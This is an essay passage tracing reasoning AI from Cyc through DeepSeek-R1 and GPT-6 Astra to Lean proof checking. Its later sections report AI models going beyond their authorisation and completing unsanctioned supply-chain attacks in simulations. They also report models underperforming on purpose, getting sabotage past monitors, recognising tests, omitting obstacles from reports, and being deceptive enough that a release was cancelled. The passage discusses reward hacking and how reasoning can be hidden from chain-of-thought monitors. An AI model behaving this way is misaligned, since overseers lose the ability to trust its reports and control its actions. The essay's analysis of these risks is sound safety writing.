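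By 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum had given up on keeping an entire knowledge base consistent. They pointed out that physics advanced for decades while its wave and particle models of light contradicted each other. Birnbaum had objected to the logicists that one mistake would make a machine's entire body of knowledge meaningless. Cyc partly answers this objection by limiting the damage to the contexts that contain the mistake.

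### Eleven hundred shortcuts

A general theorem prover could in principle answer any question whose answer follows from Cyc's assertions, but it was far too slow in practice. Lenat and Marcus call it a trap to assume that knowledge needs only one representation, because the team then spent its time looking for a fast, general method of reasoning in a very expressive logic. They think such a method probably doesn't exist.

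The team treated the content of Cyc's knowledge and the efficiency of its reasoning as separate problems. The official record of the knowledge stayed in CycL, but programmers added specialized modules that store some of it again in other forms. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of statements that one place lies inside another. A module that has worked out all such chains in advance finds the answer in one step. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. Their answers often led to a new module.

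Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023. For each part of a problem, it uses the most efficient module that can make progress, and stops when it reaches its time limit. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team switched the prover off about ten years before the 2023 paper. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

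Nilsson had expected efficient systems to keep deduction as a fallback, but in Cyc it proved useless even for that. Logic still specified what the assertions meant, and therefore what the modules should conclude, but it didn't provide a practical way to reach those conclusions. Programmers had to invent separate methods for each kind of problem.

### What the project cost and what it achieved

| | Forecast in 1987 | Reported later |
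|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | under 1 million frames | 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million assertions (2017); about 30 million assertions (2025) |
| Labour | 200 person-years | 600 person-years (2002); 2,000 (2023) |
| Cost | $50 million | $60 million (2002); $200 million (2025) |

The project's costs are uncertain. Cycorp, which took over the project at the end of 1994, claims that $100 million went into research and development over about the first decade. That is hard to reconcile with the $60 million that *Stanford Magazine* reported in 2002. The figures for 2025 come from Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

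One frame can hold many assertions, so the two are different units. Terms are closer to frames, and by 2017 Cyc had more terms than the forecast required. So Lenat's team wrote down about as much as he and Feigenbaum thought necessary, with ten times the labour. They had predicted that Cyc would then change to learning by reading, but it did not. In 2023 people still checked each assertion by hand before adding it, and Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough and its English often not good enough.

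Lenat and Feigenbaum had insisted that AI experiments must be able to prove their hypotheses wrong. No result can prove the forecast for Cyc wrong if, each time the team reaches the target amount of knowledge, one can reply that Cyc needs still more.

The project did produce working applications. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to help find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) gives a typical request: "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." The system was supposed to explain its choice of patients with a chain of reasoning. Such explanations are valuable in medicine, but a narrow expert system could do something similar, so this use of Cyc isn't evidence of general intelligence.

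Independent evidence about Cyc is scarce. It has no record of results on public benchmarks, its reasoning software is proprietary, and in 2017 Cycorp closed OpenCyc, a free version with part of its knowledge. Liu, who worked from archives rather than tests of the system, concluded that the project had failed and saw no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc. Liu also thought secrecy and insularity had made matters worse. A lack of published results is weaker evidence than a failed test, but a company with a general reasoner to sell would have had good reason to demonstrate it.

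### Smith's objection

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, criticized the project's foundations in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that they had gone straight from a plausible intuition, that intelligence requires a great deal of ordinary knowledge, to detailed plans for entering that knowledge. In his view, they had skipped conceptual questions such as what makes a representation explicit and how its meaning depends on the situation and on how the system uses it. Smith favored the view that a reasoner has to take part in the world it reasons about.

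Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that researchers understood intelligence too poorly to settle such questions in advance and should let large experiments surprise them. One surprise was that the team, which had not set out to write higher-order logic, found that it needed the expressive power. Contexts also meet part of Smith's demand, because they let a sentence be true in one setting and false in another. But somebody still has to decide which context a remark belongs to. For example, "The shop is open" is useful only to a listener who can tell which shop and what time the speaker means.

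Cyc didn't take part in the world, and the project's answer was to describe perception and movement in sentences, in enough detail for Cyc to understand people who see and move. Lenat and Marcus add that many applications need little or no contact with the physical world. Searching patient records is one example, but a general reasoner might still need such contact. Smith's argument doesn't prove that it would, and Cyc fell short in so many ways that its record can't settle the question.

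### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat wrote the paper in the last months of his life with Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models. They complained that chatbots were fluent but unreliable, using examples from 2023, before companies released reasoning models. They proposed that Cyc could check a language model's claims, explain its answers, and generate millions or billions of common-sense sentences to train it on. These would state facts that people rarely write down because everyone knows them, such as that cats can breathe.

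A language model could in turn translate English into CycL for Cyc, which had never been able to read English well. The team asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether the listener had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. The result looked almost right, but it had the date touching the object and left out the listener. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might be able to repair such drafts more easily than it could translate the English by itself.

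Their best example of a division of labour paired Cyc with statistics rather than a language model. Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic had a database of patients' genomes and diseases, but the correlations between mutations and diseases were very noisy. Cyc treated each correlation as a hypothesis and searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as a mutation that affects a protein and, ten steps later, weakens the bones. The chain might also imply that the patient had slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the database. Explaining a suggested correlation was far faster than searching for causal chains without guidance.

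Cycorp stayed in business after Lenat died. In late 2025 it listed Stephen Garrison, a former hospital chief executive, as its head. It also listed a sales director with a long career in healthcare, and it still advertised more than 1,000 reasoning modules. As far as is publicly known in October 2026, Cyc has not begun to learn on its own, as Lenat predicted it would, and Cycorp has not released the combined system he and Marcus proposed.

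### Not enough is different from not needed

Cyc tested whether a formal language and enough knowledge written in it are sufficient to produce a general reasoner. The project encoded about as much knowledge as its founders had asked for, but it did not produce one. This is strong evidence against sufficiency in the form Lenat proposed. It is weaker evidence against logic itself, because people wrote the knowledge by hand, and that manual labour may have been the obstacle. Researchers could test this if language models could write reliable CycL.

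Cyc's failure is evidence that logic isn't enough for a machine to reason well, but it doesn't show that a machine can do so without logic. Only a machine that reasons well without thinking in logic would show that. Cyc would then be a useful comparison, because another method would have succeeded where a long and well-funded attempt to use logic had failed.

Even then, the argument from understanding would still hold as a claim about knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum had no formal theory of reasoning and thought it too early to look for one. Cyc shows how far designers got by giving a machine sentences in logic, but not what they could have predicted about the machine with such a theory.

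## Language models trained to reason without a theory of reasoning

Cyc left open whether designers without a theory of reasoning can build a good reasoner that doesn't think in logic. Ten years after the 2013 dispute, OpenAI had the beginnings of such a reasoner. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that in mid-2023 his team saw the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up reasoning models. These are language models that developers train, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

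*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the company's method in enough detail for readers to check what its designers knew and what they left to training.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books had already taught it to predict the next token. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers.

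The company then trained a first version, R1-Zero, by repeating four steps:

1. Take a question whose answer a program can check, and have the model write several responses.
2. Give each response a reward by fixed rules. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. Responses also earn a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.
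3. Calculate how much better or worse each response did than its group.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The quantity in step 3 is called the advantage. For response i in a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model is asked for the sum of the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100 and writes four responses in the right format. All four get the same format reward, which cancels out, so only correctness matters.

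| Final answer | Mistake | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 735 | none | 1 | 1.73 |
| 728 | leaves out 7 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 637 | leaves out 98 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 840 | includes 105 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the correct response gets 0.75/0.433 and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433.

In step 4, calculus gives a small change in the parameters that increases the group's average value of this expression:

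min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of response i under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones, so it equals 1 before the parameters change. If a change makes the correct response 10% more probable and each wrong one 10% less probable, the correct response's contribution rises from 1.73 to 1.91, and each wrong one's rises from −0.58 to −0.52. Without D, the average rises from 0 to about 0.09. The clip function removes any gain from moving a probability past a set limit. D measures how much the model differs from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

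If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the rewards provide no training signal. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls difficult questions that the model never solves a critical challenge for such methods. One later variant, DAPO, leaves out questions whose responses are all right or all wrong. Another, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation to reduce bias. With the division, a single correct response among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct response when half the group is right. Without it, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5.

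During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions before every update. DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, so the model wrote about 5.3 million responses in total.

The team tracked progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors.

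The responses also grew longer, and more of them checked earlier steps or tried a different approach, though nobody had written a reward for this. In one response, the model squares both sides of an equation, continues for several lines of algebra, then writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the start. Reasoning in Harman's sense requires the ability to withdraw an earlier step, which never happens in a classical derivation. R1-Zero acquired a rough version of this ability from rewards for final answers.

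Its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The team first trained R1 on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly reduced performance. After further training, R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys other groups' open replications of the training, so the evidence doesn't depend on one company.

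### What the designers needed to know

DeepSeek's researchers used exact programs to check answers. They also needed calculus to adjust the parameters and probability theory to define the sampling, the advantage and the penalty for drifting. But none of this mathematics specifies when a conclusion follows from premises. The same formulas could be used to train a model to write limericks if a program could score them reliably.

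The accuracy reward does not depend on the reasoning steps. A response that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and earns as much as one that divides top and bottom by 16. But the same rule turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the right answer is 1/3. Training therefore tends to suppress a mistaken form of inference only to the extent that it produces wrong answers on the training questions. Soundness in logic is a stronger property because it guarantees that true premises lead to true conclusions under every interpretation.

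The team deliberately did not constrain the reasoning steps because it suspected that patterns of reasoning defined by people might limit what the model could discover. This is nearly the opposite of the argument from understanding.

McCarthy doubted trial and error on networks because he thought interesting behaviour would be extremely rare and a small change in an idea would seldom correspond to a small change in the network. Training on text first deals with the rarity, because V3-Base already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so there were correct solutions to reward. The second difficulty turned out not to matter much, because the method doesn't need to find the change that corresponds to an idea. It makes thousands of small changes to billions of parameters in whatever direction raises the score.

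R1's ability to reason might not have arisen without centuries of careful human writing. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3-Base had seen a large amount of written reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. The training text also included proofs and presumably logic textbooks, so a defender of logic can object that the model got its theory of reasoning from there. But premise 2 is about what the builders must understand, and DeepSeek's engineers didn't have to know which parts of that text mattered or why.

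The dependence on checkers is a more serious limitation. No fixed rule can score an essay, so for such tasks DeepSeek used another neural network that predicts which response people would prefer. DeepSeek used this network only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Training on mathematics does carry over somewhat to other subjects. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites one finding that it carries over better than training on worked examples does, and another that the transfer is uneven and rarer tasks need their own training data.

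### From contest answers to research problems

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write full proofs, and markers deduct points for gaps. The scores therefore reflect the quality of the steps, which a contest graded only on numerical answers can't show. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, whereas DeepMind's AlphaProof had written its proofs in the formal language Lean a year earlier. The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions, and former medallists graded OpenAI's at the company's request.

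GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has gone much further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, a model faces unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes.

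ARC Prize also observed that Astra expressed the mechanics of the games as logical rules, in a shorthand of its own, and used them to plan its moves. This resembles McCarthy's Advice Taker, except that nobody supplied the rules or the language. It suggests that something like logical notation is useful to a reasoner even if its designers never ask for it. But the notation came from training, so it isn't evidence that designers have to start from logic.

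OpenAI attributes Astra to research on pretraining (the initial training on text), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment, but doesn't give the kind of detail that DeepSeek gave for R1. R1 is therefore better evidence about what designers need to know, while Astra shows how capable such systems have become. Pachocki's essay has a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand", which makes it less likely that OpenAI has an unpublished theory of correct inference.

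Premise 2 is false as a claim about building reasoning systems. Denying that these models reason could rescue it, but only if "reasoning" excluded writing proofs and working out the rules of unfamiliar games. The argument would then no longer apply to the machines its defenders worried about.

### Two tests, two rankings

The claim about knowledge is harder to dismiss, though some of the familiar evidence for it is out of date. Researchers found that language models, like the students at Plymouth, judged arguments partly by how believable the conclusions were. But the models tested predate reasoning training, so the result may not hold for Astra. Results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that current models rely less on familiar content, although playing a game is not the same as judging an argument whose conclusion seems false.

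R1 was oddly sensitive to how people phrased their requests. Adding a few solved examples to a question, a standard way of helping earlier models, consistently made its answers worse, so DeepSeek advised users just to describe the problem. Astra's results also depend heavily on the set-up. When ARC Prize used a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, Astra's score at the same reasoning setting rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. The difference has an ordinary explanation, since a person who kept losing his train of thought would also play badly. Still, anyone who saw only the lower score would have greatly underestimated the model.

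For safety, what matters more is whether a model will exceed its instructions. OpenAI built a test for this after an incident in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity scenarios, described in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026). It counted how often a model carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Both organisations compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

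| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AI Security Institute: completed a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks far safer than Sol in one test and several times more dangerous in the other. Both results may be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. The institute also ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced the results. In some runs, Astra wrote that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Each test provides information about the situations it covers, but nobody had a theory that predicted how the ranking would change between them.

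More testing helps only up to a point. The news agency RBC-Ukraine, in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying in December that it wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". Testing Sinick's window shade does not change how much light it blocks, but more capable models, according to the article, notice signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour.

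### Do the written steps reflect the computation?

A reasoning model seems to offer a way around these difficulties, because people and programs can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

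Reading the steps helps only if they reflect the computation that leads to the answer, and DeepSeek's accuracy reward doesn't require this. A response gets the same reward whether or not it accurately describes how the network arrived at 735. The steps are more likely to reflect the computation when the problem is hard, since a model may not need to write anything to solve an easy one. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can use the text as working memory, and on a long problem it will probably have to write down the results it needs later.

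Much also depends on whether a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models were bad at this, which was reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request will also have difficulty hiding anything in it. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, its official safety documentation, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in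 how well one can monitor its reasoning.

These findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the idea that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems.

That protection could weaken. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, networks that run the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation before producing each word. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI,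 examined how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write. Better text prediction and some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Wang and his colleagues regard both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

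OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The model's system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, shows more signs of recognising evaluations, and more often leaves known obstacles out of its reports. Some of the methods that let developers build a reasoner without a theory of reasoning are thus also making it harder to find out what the reasoner is doing.

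### A capable model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some ways, including on "laziness", but fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

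This case counts against Beckstead's assumption that developers will notice any serious gap in their understanding because their machines will stop working. GPT-6.1 Astra worked well enough for OpenAI to schedule its release, and the company found the faults because it tested for them specifically. A machine can therefore be useful while lacking something it needs to be safe. However, OpenAI did find the faults before release, without a formal theory of reasoning.

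Such a theory probably would not have prevented them either. Classical logic can show that "this action is out of scope" follows from an instruction, but in the institute's simulations Astra sometimes correctly reached that conclusion and then took the action anyway. To predict this, a theory would have to explain how a model gets from its conclusions to its actions.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would keep the same base model, investigate the root cause of the deception, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Such training may work even if the investigation doesn't find the cause, but then further tests will be the only evidence that it worked.

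### Studying the network afterwards

Researchers might also gain understanding after building a network, by studying it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. At each token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. People can read the model's prediction of the next token from the final list, but they can't make sense of the intermediate lists.

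Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates these lists into words. For each layer ℓ, it measures how small changes in the list at that layer would alter the final lists at the same position and later ones, averaged over positions and a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Researchers multiply an intermediate list by J_ℓ and then convert the result into a score for each word, as the model does at its last layer. The highest-scoring words are those that the intermediate list generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, even if the model never says them in this case.

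When Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the count. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens picks out, models could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. So a model does some of its reasoning without writing it down, and researchers can partly read it.

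The lens can also reveal hidden aims. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had been absent. The lens thus addresses a weakness of ordinary tests, which can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well because it recognises the test.

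The malicious coder is a favourable example, because the researchers already knew what was wrong with it. Finding "trick" at a middle layer is a good reason to investigate a model, but its absence doesn't rule out a problem. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. But the method doesn't require access to a company's private systems, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

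Their last experiment is better evidence of understanding, because it tested a prediction. If a model's silent reasoning uses things it might say later, then changing what it would say should change how it acts, even when it doesn't say it. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the representations this training had added largely reversed the improvement. The researchers had reached this partial theory of how the model reasons through calculus and experiment, without a formal account of valid inference. That counts against premise 3, which equates understanding reasoning with having a formal theory of it. But what they learned is far from enough to predict what a model will do in an untested situation.

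People also need this understanding before they come to rely on the model. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, the day before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. One assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, will spend four months on questions including whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's safeguards.

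## Proof checkers: logic as a test of what a trained system produces

People can decide whether to trust what a network produces by studying its inner workings or, in mathematics, by using logic to check its argument directly. The best-known software for such checks is Lean, the proof assistant that AlphaProof used at the 2024 Olympiad.

### How Lean checks three lines about a swan

Programmers sort data into types, such as whole numbers, text and dates, so that a computer can reject a program that tries to take the square root of a date. Lean also treats each mathematical statement as a type, whose members are the proofs of that statement. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every x is a function that takes any particular x and returns a proof that it holds for that x. To check a proof, Lean only has to check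 that it has the right type.

The derivation about the bird on the pond takes three lines:

```
theorem pond (Bird : Type) (S W : Bird → Prop) (a : Bird) (h1 : ∀ x, S x → W x) (h2 : S a) : W a :=
  have h3 : S a → W a := h1 a
  h3 h2
```

The first line states the theorem. Its givens are birds, two properties S and W that a bird may have, a particular bird a, a proof h1 that every swan is white, and a proof h2 that a is a swan. The statement to prove, W a, comes after the last single colon. The second line applies h1 to a, which gives a proof, h3, that if a is a swan, a is white. The third line applies h3 to h2 to prove that a is white. If we wrote "h3 h1" instead, Lean would reject the line, because h3 has to be applied to a proof that a is a swan, which h1 is not.

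Hardly anyone writes research proofs in this much detail. People and AI systems mostly use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction" that construct the detailed proof. Bugs in a tactic, or in the language model that chose it, are tolerable because the finished proof still has to pass Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program that checks types. Anyone who doubts the kernel can check the proof with another kernel written by different people.

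Someone who receives a Lean proof from an untrusted source should still check it for the word "sorry" and for extra axioms. Lean accepts "sorry" in place of any missing step, with a warning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean proofs OpenAI published for ten results in August 2026 contain no "sorry". Extra axioms matter because a false one can make a false theorem provable. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

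### AlphaProof's loop

Lean rejects an invalid step even if it happens to lead to the right answer, which makes it a much stricter source of rewards than the answer-checking that DeepSeek used for R1. The difficulty was a shortage of examples. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people had written very little mathematics in formal languages compared with what exists in ordinary prose. AlphaProof made its own examples in a loop:

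1. A language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean. DeepMind started with about a million.
2. A second network looks for a proof or a disproof of each formal statement. It suggests steps, Lean applies them and shows what remains to be proved, and a search procedure based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, decides which attempts to continue.
3. When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, training makes the network more likely to suggest steps like those in it. The network can then solve harder problems, which provide further training.

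A press release from Nature Asia (2025) gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, far more than the million problems DeepMind started with. Some of the translations were presumably wrong, but the network can still learn from a mistranslated problem. If Lean accepts a proof of it, the proof is correct and worth learning from. If the mistake has made the statement false, the network can learn from disproving it.

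A mistranslation does matter to someone who wants the answer to the original question. At the Olympiad, people therefore translated the problems by hand.

The trained network could not solve the most difficult problems without further training. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an additional stage in which AlphaProof generates millions of variants of an unsolved problem, such as special cases or slightly weaker claims, and trains on them. This adapts the network to that one problem but takes a great deal of computing.

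AlphaProof solved three of the five problems that weren't geometry, including the hardest in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of it. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the solutions and awarded 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

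### Certainty, reach and cost

The natural-language systems of 2025 scored higher within the students' time limits, and nobody had to translate the problems for them. The two contests had different problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the informal method was clearly faster and easier to apply. However, experts had to read the proofs, which is manageable for six problems a year. For research, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, consider the unreliability of language models a limit on their usefulness and propose generating formal proofs as a remedy.

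Developers no longer have to choose between the two methods, because general language models can now write Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how the company got its August results. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. People prepared manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

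In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalize and verify it.

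Formalization isn't always this easy. The Lean project runs a public benchmark of theorems that are hard to formalize, most of which already have a known informal proof. Its organizers hoped that publicly available models would fail on most of the latest set at launch. A system can therefore be given a correct proof and still fail to translate it into Lean, so the lack of a formal proof is only weak evidence that an argument is wrong.

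### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed full or partial solutions to open problems in many branches of mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

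About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could be flawed.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The company revised another 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

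Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. Lean's kernel catches sign errors that a tired reader might miss. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the majority that nobody had checked in Lean.

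Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Suppose that a model gives correct proofs for 350 of 4,000 problems, and that for 1% of the rest it writes a wrong proof that looks right. This adds about 37 wrong proofs to the 350 correct ones, so nearly a tenth of the apparent successes are wrong, although fewer than one problem in a hundred has a misleading proof. These numbers are invented, and readers would need to know how the model behaves when it fails to replace them with real ones. They don't need this information to judge a proof that Lean has checked, because it doesn't matter how many times the model failed first.

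Mathematicians have found it hard to check the remaining proofs by reading them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Others were more positive, including Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

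### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches the claim they meant to prove.

Consider the twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove for more than a century. It says that however far one counts, there is still a larger prime number p for which p + 2 is also prime, as with 11 and 13. With ∃ for "there is", one can write it like this:

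∀N ∃p (p is prime ∧ p > N ∧ p + 2 is prime)

Someone in a hurry might write this instead:

∀N ∃p (p is prime ∧ (p > N → p + 2 is prime))

The second version looks reasonable, but choosing p = 3 for every N is enough to prove it. If N is less than 3, the condition holds because 5 is prime. If N is 3 or more, the condition still holds, because 3 isn't greater than N and logicians count an "if … then" statement as true when its first part is false. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the theorem is true, but the theorem has no bearing on whether twin primes run out.

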